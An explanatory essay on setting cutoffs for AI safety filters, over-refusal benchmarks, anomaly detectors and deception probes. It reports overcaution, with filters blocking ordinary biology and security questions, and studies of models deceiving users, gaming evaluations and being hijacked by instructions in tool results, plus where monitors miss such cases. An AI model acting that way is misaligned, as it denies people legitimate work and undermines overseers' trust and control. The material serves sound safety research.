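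The evidence on attacks is promising but limited. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The newest design may well be stronger, but luck could explain why testers found only one vulnerability in it. The bounty rules and the protected models also differed between the tests.

No tester found a way to get detailed answers to all eight questions from the newest system. The same was true of the previous design during its paid testing program, but experts outside the program later found a way, using automated tools and substantial effort.

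### A wider margin for a stronger model

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cyber filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. Widening the margin has the same effect as lowering the cutoff. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. It also published four categories of cyber request and how it intended the filters to handle each.

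| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better controls on access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

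Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. The US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. To return the model to the market, it nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

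At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Five percent is a hundred times the 0.05 percent in Cunningham and colleagues' test, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects. If the filters independently stopped 0.25 percent of exchanges, a session of 20 would have a 4.9 percent chance of at least one block.

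An average block rate doesn't show whose requests get blocked. In an informal test, seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered every question. The samples are too small to show that the filters were stricter with high-school biology than with virology, but the filters blocked most of the questions in both subjects.

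According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, rather than just raising the cutoff. Unlike a higher cutoff, a better classifier can reduce false positives without letting more dangerous requests through.

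Anthropic's later system cards continue to tie the margin to the model's ability. The first, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, appeared in July. Opus 5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for vetted customers. Opus 5's filters let any user look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but still blocked searches in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic reported that these filters had nearly the same coverage of harmful requests as Fable 5's and blocked defensive work far less often. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, cites Anthropic's figure of 85 percent fewer triggers and notes that on one benchmark the filters triggered 5 percent of the time instead of 42. He calls this a great trade for anyone who can accept slightly less than perfect coverage, and asks why Anthropic could not apply the improvement to Fable.

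In September, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same permission to search source code as Opus 5, but "opted for a wider safety margin" because Fable 5.1 was more capable. Its filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. A wider margin is reasonable when a missed attack could do more damage. Outside testing suggested that the filters were hard to beat. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to get useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded on two, both dual-use.

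However, Anthropic's statements about false positives depend on how it defines them. The Fable 5.1 card counts only "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Anthropic intends to block dual-use biology, so a vaccine researcher's blocked question about a virus is not a false positive, although it would be if errors were judged by actual danger. Permitting searches in source code therefore changed both what the filters block and what counts as an error.

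### Tests of excessive refusal

Models also refuse requests without a separate filter, and several benchmarks measure how often they do so needlessly. The best known is XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024), which has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). A model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse a user who wants to "kill a process", meaning to stop a computer program, an example given in *CourtGuard* (2026).

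*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports XSTest results for models that are now old. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 94 percent of the safe prompts, OpenAI's o1 answered 93 percent and Claude 3.5 answered 88 percent. The first two are practically tied, since one percentage point is only two or three of the 250 prompts. The figures also depend on counting partial refusals as refusals, so a model that gives a useful answer but leaves something out gets the same mark as one that gives no answer.

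*OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts, a harder set of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. It covers 32 models and rightly calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can often help without giving the harmful part of an answer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 prompts of 12 types and a second test in which the context builds up over several turns. It records full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal separately, so readers can choose their own cutoff.

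Anthropic's own test has harmful and harmless prompts on 16 subjects in seven languages. Anthropic runs it both without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) and with the one its Claude.ai service uses.

| Model | Harmful requests: unsafe replies, without → with system prompt | Harmless requests: refusals, without → with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
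| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

The instructions work much like a lower cutoff. In all four models, they reduced unsafe replies and increased needless refusals. But the trade-off is better in some models than in others. With the instructions, Fable 5 had fewer errors of both kinds than Sonnet 5.

The refusal rates are a poor guide to what users of Fable experienced, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra filters it uses in the finished product. Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of the harmless requests in this test, but the deployed version blocked more than a third of the questions in the informal exam. A benchmark of excessive refusal can detect a badly set filter only if the evaluator tests the whole product. It also needs the right prompts, because a question about how to kill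 a process doesn't test the same thing as a toxicologist's question about a poison.

### Who gets blocked, and who gets an exemption

Biologists and security researchers get most of the false positives because their ordinary work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. After the August update, Fable 5 answered more questions from patients, students and doctors, but it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

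A false positive does less harm when the blocked request goes to a weaker model than when it is refused outright, which is an argument for accepting more false positives. Mowshowitz defended the cautious launch on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that without the filters Anthropic would not have released the stronger model, so users would have had the weaker one 100 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. This is convincing for most users, but a virologist whose every question goes to the weaker model pays more for Fable and gains nothing from it. Silicon Canals reported that Fable could not explain what a prion (an infectious protein) is without falling back to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

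Developers have begun to replace the single cutoff with different ones for different users. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, and The Context (2026) describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as another example of this approach. For Opus 5, cyber defenders could apply for exemptions from the blocks on searching for flaws, and companies could apply for exemptions from the blocks on break-in testing too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can now apply to use the company's latest model through its two verification programs.

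The argument for giving vetted users a separate cutoff is that a smaller share of their requests is dangerous. In the second row of the invented example above, the filters block 855 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones, so 63 percent of blocks are correct. Suppose vetted users also send a million harmless requests but only 10 dangerous ones. With the same error rates, the filters would block about 9 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of blocks would be correct. Real specialists would probably have even more harmless requests blocked, since so much of their work resembles dangerous work.

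Vetting doesn't remove the cutoff problem, because the developer must now decide whom to admit. An impostor who gets in can make many requests under looser rules, while an independent researcher or a student without an institution may be kept out despite having a good reason to ask. Anthropic limits the danger from impostors by keeping data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, so that it can look for misuse afterwards. It also loosens the safeguards selectively. When Fable 5 came out, security customers still had the biology filter and biologists still had the cyber filter, and Heloir Yan pointed out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that nobody could buy a version with every safeguard off.

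Exemptions and appeals only help people who know a filter has stopped them. Fable 5's apps told users when the app switched to a weaker model, but The Context reported that Anthropic had deliberately made some safeguards on AI research invisible. A researcher who gets a worse answer without explanation may blame the model or the question, and cannot report a false positive. Hidden safeguards make it harder for attackers to learn where the cutoff is, but the developer also misses complaints that would show the cutoff is in the wrong place.

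## Alarm levels in anomaly detectors

Anthropic's filters learned from examples of forbidden and permitted content. An *anomaly detector* learns only what is normal, and raises an alarm when an input, a model's internal activity or its behavior is far from normal. Such detectors are appealing because nobody has examples of every danger, but they can flag harmless cases that are unusual and miss dangerous ones that look normal.

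The developer first needs a set of cases known to be normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) considers a defender who receives a finished network, knows nothing about its training, and has only a trusted set of samples on which the network behaves normally. The defender must detect outputs that come from internal mechanisms absent from that set. Trusted sets are often incomplete. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted its detector to easy examples because developers may have no trusted data on hard ones. Such a detector may raise alarms about questions that are merely difficult.

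### Distance from normal cases

A common anomaly score is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used to detect images unlike a neural network's training data. An engineer records a list of numbers for each normal case, such as the *activations* (the values a network computes internally) at one layer. From these lists the engineer calculates the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance of a new case x is

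d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

A deviation adds more to the distance when it is in a direction in which normal cases vary little. Suppose each case consists of two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A case with the values 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1. A case with the values 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, because one number is rarely high when the other is low.

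To set the cutoff, the engineer calculates the distances of new normal cases and puts the cutoff at a chosen percentile. The cases should be new because the detector fits the data that shaped it too closely. If the two numbers follow bell-shaped distributions, the 99th percentile is about 3.0, so only the case with 2 and −2 raises an alarm. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a robotics study, tried cutoffs at the 90th, 95th and 100th percentiles. Mahalanobis distance identified every unfamiliar case at all three, but it tended to overfit the calibration data. Most of the other scores overlapped for normal and unfamiliar cases, so moving the cutoff only changed which cases were misclassified.

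The example above uses two numbers, but one layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096, so a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler distance within each layer, which accounts for how much each number varies but ignores correlations. In the example, that distance would be 2.8 for both cases.

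The way a score is calculated can limit the choice of cutoff. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) rescales distances so that the 5th percentile of the training data becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. If everything beyond the 95th percentile also scores 1, no cutoff can bring the false positive rate below about 5 percent unless it stops all alarms. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures a request's distance to the nearer of two groups, known safe requests and known unsafe ones. This score is high only for requests that resemble neither group, so a familiar attack raises no alarm.

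### A probe for deception

A linear probe, the weighted sum of activations that Anthropic uses in its filters, can also raise alarms about a model's behavior. Deception probes learn from examples of deception, so they are not pure anomaly detectors, but engineers often set their cutoffs from normal data in the same way. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from AISI, describe the steps for one widely tested probe:

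1. Give a model statements of fact, each with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive.
2. Cut the last five words from each statement, and record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens that remain.
3. Train the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.
4. Score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over all the tokens of the answer.
5. Set the cutoff so that 1 percent of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, raise an alarm.

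*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model is told to act as an honest or a deceptive person and the statement begins "The blue whale is the". The text stops before the statement becomes true or false, so the probe has to pick up the effect of the instruction.

A small mistake in setting the cutoff can greatly change the results. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce the results Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published for this probe in 2025. They found that the released code had set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of individual token scores instead of the average scores of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive replies detected in a role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent.

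The two methods differ because long replies contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 normal replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. The high scores make up 0.2 percent of the tokens, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. A cutoff just above 0.1 would raise alarms on 2 percent of the replies, twice the intended 1 percent.

### Ten dangerous cases in a million

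Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A detector that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests, with a false positive rate of 1 percent, raises 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Correct share of alarms at 95% detection | Correct share at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.05% |
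| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% | 33% |

Reducing the false positive rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent makes an alarm almost a hundred times as likely to be correct, while raising the detection rate from 50 percent to 95 percent less than doubles that likelihood.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records are evidence of an attack. Even if software for detecting break-ins flagged all 20, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent and the same false positive rate, 58 percent of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson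 doubted that any detector could reach such a low false positive rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

### Two customary reporting points

Researchers often summarize a detector by its performance at a single cutoff. For detectors of unfamiliar inputs, they usually report the false positive rate at the cutoff that catches 95 percent of those inputs. For deception probes, they often report the detection rate at the cutoff that gives a 1 percent false positive rate. Another common summary, the *AUROC* (area under the ROC curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

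These figures can rank detectors differently. Suppose detector A gives 80 percent of dangerous cases higher scores than any normal case but cannot distinguish the other 20 percent from normal cases. Detector B separates all dangerous cases moderately well. Its scores for normal and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 2.5 standard deviations apart.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
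|---|---|---|
| Detection at 1% false positives | 80% | 57% |
| False positives at 95% detection | 75% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Detection at 0.01% false positives | 80% | 11% |

To raise its detection from 80 to 95 percent, detector A must flag three quarters of the dangerous cases that look normal, and therefore three quarters of the normal ones. Detector B has a lower false positive rate at 95 percent detection and a better AUROC. But a service with a million requests a day could not handle 200,000 false alarms, so its operators would do better with detector A. They need false positive rates far below 1 percent, and they could not predict from detector B's 57 percent detection at the 1 percent point that its detection would fall to 11 percent at those lower rates.

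In real data on high-stakes requests, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that the cutoff may determine which of two detectors performs better. At a cutoff meant to limit false alarms to 5 percent, an activation probe caught 50 percent of the cases and a monitor that used only the text caught 38 percent. At a cutoff meant to limit them to 10 percent, the probe caught 65 percent and the text monitor caught 67 percent. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

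The more consistent finding is that a monitor with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at a strict cutoff. A monitor that combined text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957 on the same requests, but caught only 64 percent at the 5 percent cutoff. Gao also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in tool results are meant to hijack an AI agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts, but at the 5 percent cutoff it detected none of the 38 cases in which a hijacking succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

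*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that sometimes gave users false reports about office and shopping tasks. The probe read the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe ranked the transcripts very well, with an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the cutoff. The last column assumes an honest task of 16 turns, the average across all the models tested, and independent errors.

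| False positives per turn | False reports caught | Chance of a false alarm per honest task |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues report perfect detection at 5 percent false positives, but they measured detection per task and false positives per turn. If an operator reviews whole tasks, that cutoff might flag more than half of the honest ones. Errors within a task are probably not independent, which would lower the figure. Gao shows that the false positive rate for a task of n turns can be anywhere from the rate per turn to n times that rate, so an operator has to measure it directly.

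### Results on new kinds of data

Deception probes are often nearly perfect on data like their training examples and much worse on other data. Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies by Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information needed to separate the two kinds of reply.

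The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one test, the model had to play a Boeing spokesperson protecting the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model stepping out of its assigned role. Choosing the best of 16 specialized probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results. In a fairer test on synthetic data, where the type of deception was known in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

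*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split. Three of its five probes ranked familiar examples perfectly. On one new dataset, four of the five scored above 0.95, but on a role-playing dataset none scored above 0.706. The easier dataset resembled the training data because its honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions.

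Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behavior or a belief by lying, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they had the correct information. Such models are closer to the danger that developers worry about than models that lie when instructed to. The table gives medians for the standard probe and for a new one that reads the activations when a model answers the question "did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that raise no alarm.

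| Probe | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained to lie | AUROC, instructed → trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

The standard probe could still rank the replies fairly well, but its cutoff, set on ordinary instructions, no longer separated lies from honest replies well. If it still raised false alarms on 1 percent of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5 percent of lies. The new probe had the same AUROC but did better at its own cutoff. Moving the cutoff could recover some of the standard probe's performance, but an operator would need examples of the new kind of lie to know where to set it.

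### Cutoffs with a guaranteed false-alarm rate

*Conformal* methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. The operator sets aside n normal cases and compares each new case with them:

p = (1 + number of normal cases at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1).

The detector raises an alarm when p is at or below the chosen rate. With 999 normal cases and a rate of 1 percent, it raises one if nine or fewer of them are at least as unusual as the new case. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) explains that a normal case then has at most a 1 percent chance of raising an alarm.

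With n normal cases, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent requires at least 9,999 normal cases. The guarantee is also only an average over the sets of normal cases the operator might have collected. With 19 cases, a cutoff at the highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on average, but an unlucky set could give a much higher one. Gao asks for 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit, which takes 59 normal cases for a limit of 5 percent and about 30,000 for 0.01 percent. Gao's test of a web-browsing agent had only 23 independent normal cases, too few even for a 10 percent limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly did not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

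Operators often want to try several cutoffs before choosing one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on the false positive rate that holds for every cutoff at once, so the operator can look at the scores first. It also shows how to control the expected share of alarms that are false, which matters more to a reviewer. Controlling that share is very hard when danger is rare. The usual procedure can accept 10 alarms out of a million cases, with an expected 10 percent of them false, only if each alarm has a p-value of one in a million or less. To get p-values that small, the operator would need almost a million normal cases for comparison.

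All these guarantees depend on the new normal cases being *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, as if someone had shuffled them together. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the calibration and test cases used different tasks. The cutoff was meant to keep false alarms below 10 percent, but one probe raised them on 14 of 75 normal cases, or 18.7 percent. If the two sets had been exchangeable, a result that bad would have occurred less than 0.2 percent of the time. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 20 percent.

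An overall guarantee can also hide differences between groups. At the 5 percent cutoff, the text monitor in the same test raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of normal cases overall but on 14 percent of those involving the messaging service Slack. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well a detector catches real anomalies, so one that assigned scores at random would meet it.

### Drift

The same cutoff can produce different error rates as users, tasks or the monitored model change, a problem called *drift*. Strict cutoffs are proportionally more sensitive to it. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by half a standard deviation. A false positive rate of 1 percent would rise to 3.4 percent, while a rate of 0.01 percent would rise to 0.064 percent. On a million normal requests a day, the stricter cutoff would produce about 640 false alarms instead of 100.

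Longer inputs can have this effect. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google's probes trained on short inputs failed to generalize to long ones. Training on long inputs helped but was more than ten times as expensive. Further training of the monitored model can also make a probe outdated. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which truth probes had an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar subjects after reinforcement learning, even though that training did not target the probes.

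An operator can recalibrate a detector by resetting its cutoff on recent cases. This restores the expected number of alarms but can hide the fact that the detector now misses more dangerous cases, which only shows up in tests with known dangerous cases. The recent cases may also include dangerous ones that went undetected. If the operator treats them as normal, the new cutoff may be too high to catch similar ones.

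### Review capacity and alarm fatigue

Many operators set the cutoff by the number of alarms their staff can check. If reviewers can check 50 out of a million requests a day, the cutoff goes just below the 50th-highest score. This is practical, but it makes the verdict depend on traffic. When traffic doubles, the team must raise the cutoff or leave some alarms unchecked, so a request that would be reviewed on a quiet day may not be reviewed on a busy day.

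*RangeAD* (2026) describes a related default, in which the cutoff depends on the number of anomalies the operator expects. If the operator expects 100, the detector flags the 100 most unusual cases, whether the true number is 500 or zero.

Another option is to wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes a detector useless, and it proposes policies that specify how long to wait before responding. Suppose a team acts only after two alarms about the same user. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1 percent would fall to 0.01 percent, while a detection rate of 95 percent would fall only to about 90 percent. But a harmless user with unusual work will probably set off the detector repeatedly, so the false positive rate would fall by less than this.

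Too many false alarms can also lead people to stop checking them. Axelsson assumed the small office had one security officer, who also had other duties. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, only about 2 percent of alarms would be correct, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. Even if about half the alarms were correct, the officer might learn to ignore them, although there would be few enough to investigate them all. These were judgments, not measurements, and Axelsson called for research on what proportion of false alarms a security officer would tolerate.

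If Axelsson is right, a team can stop more dangerous cases by using a cutoff that flags fewer of them. Suppose a low cutoff flags 95 percent of dangerous cases, but tired reviewers recognize only 60 percent of those. The team stops 57 percent of all dangerous cases. If a higher cutoff flags 70 percent and reviewers with fewer alarms recognize 90 percent of those, the team stops 63 percent.

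## Reporting results at every cutoff

The right cutoff depends on how many alarms a team can check and how much harm a missed case would do. People who publish test results rarely know either for all their readers, so they can publish the results at every cutoff as a curve and let readers look up the point that fits their situation.

### Two curves from ten requests

The ten invented requests A to J, four of them dangerous, are enough to draw a curve of results at every cutoff. Each step down in the cutoff blocks one more request.

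| Cutoff | Requests blocked | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.80 | A, B | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.70 | A to C | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.60 | A to D | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.50 | A to E | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.40 | A to F | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.30 | A to G | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0 | A to J | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The ROC curve for these results plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier blocks nothing. As the cutoff falls, the curve moves up by a quarter for each dangerous request blocked and right by a sixth for each harmless one. Readers can see from the curve that 0.70 is a poor choice, because it blocks one more harmless request than 0.80 and no more dangerous ones.

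The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.875, because the dangerous request scores higher than the harmless one in 21 of the 24 possible pairs.

A precision-recall curve uses the same cutoffs but plots precision against recall (the true positive rate). Unlike the ROC curve, it changes with the base rate. If there were 100 copies of every harmless request, the ROC curve and its area would stay the same, but precision at a cutoff of 0.40 would fall from 67 percent to 2 percent (4 correct blocks out of 204). Average precision, a common summary of the curve that averages the precision at each dangerous request, would fall from 0.85 to 0.51. When dangerous requests are rare, a precision-recall curve therefore gives a much better idea of how many of the blocked requests reviewers see will be harmless.

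### Equal areas

Two classifiers with the same area under the ROC curve can be suited to different jobs. Suppose classifier X scores 60 percent of dangerous cases above every harmless case, but doesn't separate the rest from harmless ones. Classifier Y scores every dangerous case above 60 percent of the harmless cases, but doesn't separate dangerous cases from the other 40 percent. Both have an area of 0.80.

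| False positive rate | Dangerous cases X catches | Dangerous cases Y catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

If 10 of a million daily requests are dangerous, then at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, X would catch six a day and Y would catch one every 40 days. But a team that wants to find every dangerous case among a few hundred, and has time to check almost half of them, should use Y.

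The area hides this difference because it gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100 percent. If a service can't tolerate more than 1 percent false positives, 99 percent of that range is irrelevant to it. Analysts sometimes calculate the area for only part of the range, which helps, but they then have to choose a cutoff for that part.

In 2009 the statistician David Hand made a deeper criticism of comparing classifiers by the area under the curve. He showed that this amounts to averaging each classifier's losses over many possible views of how much worse one kind of error is than the other, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. Two classifiers may therefore face different standards. Hand objected that the relative harm of the errors belongs to the problem and should not change with the classifier. He proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights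 for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that this result assumes users always choose the best cutoff for their costs, and that the area has a consistent meaning under other assumptions. The area is also still a valid measure of how well a classifier ranks pairs. Hand's objection matters most when someone uses the area to choose which filter to install. Two filters that rank pairs equally well may not be interchangeable, as X and Y show.

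### Decision curves

An ROC curve doesn't say how many false positives a correct block is worth. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curves for medical tests in 2006 to include this. A decision curve plots

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p),

where n is the number of cases and p is the probability of danger at which a user would find blocking and allowing equally acceptable. Someone who would block a request with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous has p = 0.10. The factor p/(1 − p) is then 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one correct block.

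For each value of p, the classifier blocks every request that scores at least p. The curve also includes two simple policies for comparison, blocking everything and blocking nothing. These are the results for the ten requests:

| p | Use the classifier | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.03 | −1.00 | 0 |
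| 0.80 | 0.20 | −2.00 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.10 is worth as much as 10 correct blocks per 100 requests with no false positives. At p = 0.10, the classifier is hardly better than blocking everything. At p = 0.70, it is worse than blocking nothing, because it blocks the harmless request C, which scores 0.75, and one false positive now cancels more than two correct blocks. With only ten requests, that dip could easily be chance, but in a large test it would be a good reason for users with p = 0.70 not to rely on the classifier.

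Decision curves also reveal poor calibration, which ROC curves do not. Halving every score would reduce the classifier's net benefit at p = 0.50 from 0.10 to zero. The main drawback of decision curves is that readers have to know their own p, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be for them.

### A sweep of eleven models

Researchers can also repeat a whole safety test at different cutoffs. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, a study of behaviors such as deceiving users and gaming evaluations. They tested 11 open-weight models on 1,052 invented scenarios, many of them set in workplaces. A judge model then checked each answer against a list of warning signs. The score was the share of signs that applied, with more weight on stronger evidence, and a scenario counted as risky if it scored above 0.3. If a list had 12 equally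 weighted signs, at least four would have to apply for the scenario to count as risky.

When Kumarage and colleagues raised the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of scenarios counted as risky fell roughly in a straight line for every model. For glm-4.7, it fell from 89.6 to 51.3 percent, or about 5 points for each step of 0.05. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.95 between any two cutoffs. Kumarage and colleagues found no gap in the scores separating safe models from unsafe ones, and concluded that choosing a cutoff is a judgment about acceptable risk.

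The order of the models was slightly less stable than they say. They write that Qwen3-235B had the highest rate at every cutoff, but their figures put glm-4.7 above it at 0.1 (89.6 against 87.4 percent) and 0.5 (51.3 against 49.7 percent). Some of the sweep's figures also conflict with the study's main results. In the sweep, glm-5 scored above 0.1 in 48.2 percent of scenarios, but the main results record at least one warning sign in only 25.8 percent.

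The main results are a safer basis for comparison. Counting any warning sign is the same as using a cutoff of zero. The last column below shows how high each model's worst 5 percent of scores are.

| Model | Scenarios with any warning sign | Scenarios above 0.3 | Score exceeded in 5% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-5 | 25.8% | 14.5% | 0.714 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 24.1% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.4% | 31.5% | 0.841 |
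| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.4% | 32.3% | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.1% | 55.3% | 0.940 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.5% | 58.7% | 0.886 |
| glm-4.7 | 75.5% | 70.5% | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.1% | 72.7% | 0.965 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 looks safer than GPT-OSS-20B at the default cutoff of 0.3, but less safe at a cutoff of zero, where any warning sign counts, and in its worst scenarios. Its 3-point lead at 0.3 could be chance, but its 8-point deficit at zero almost certainly isn't. Even glm-5, the safest model at 0.3, has slightly higher scores in its worst scenarios than MiniMax-M2.5. Yet across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.94. A high correlation is good evidence that a ranking holds overall, but particular pairs of models can still change order.

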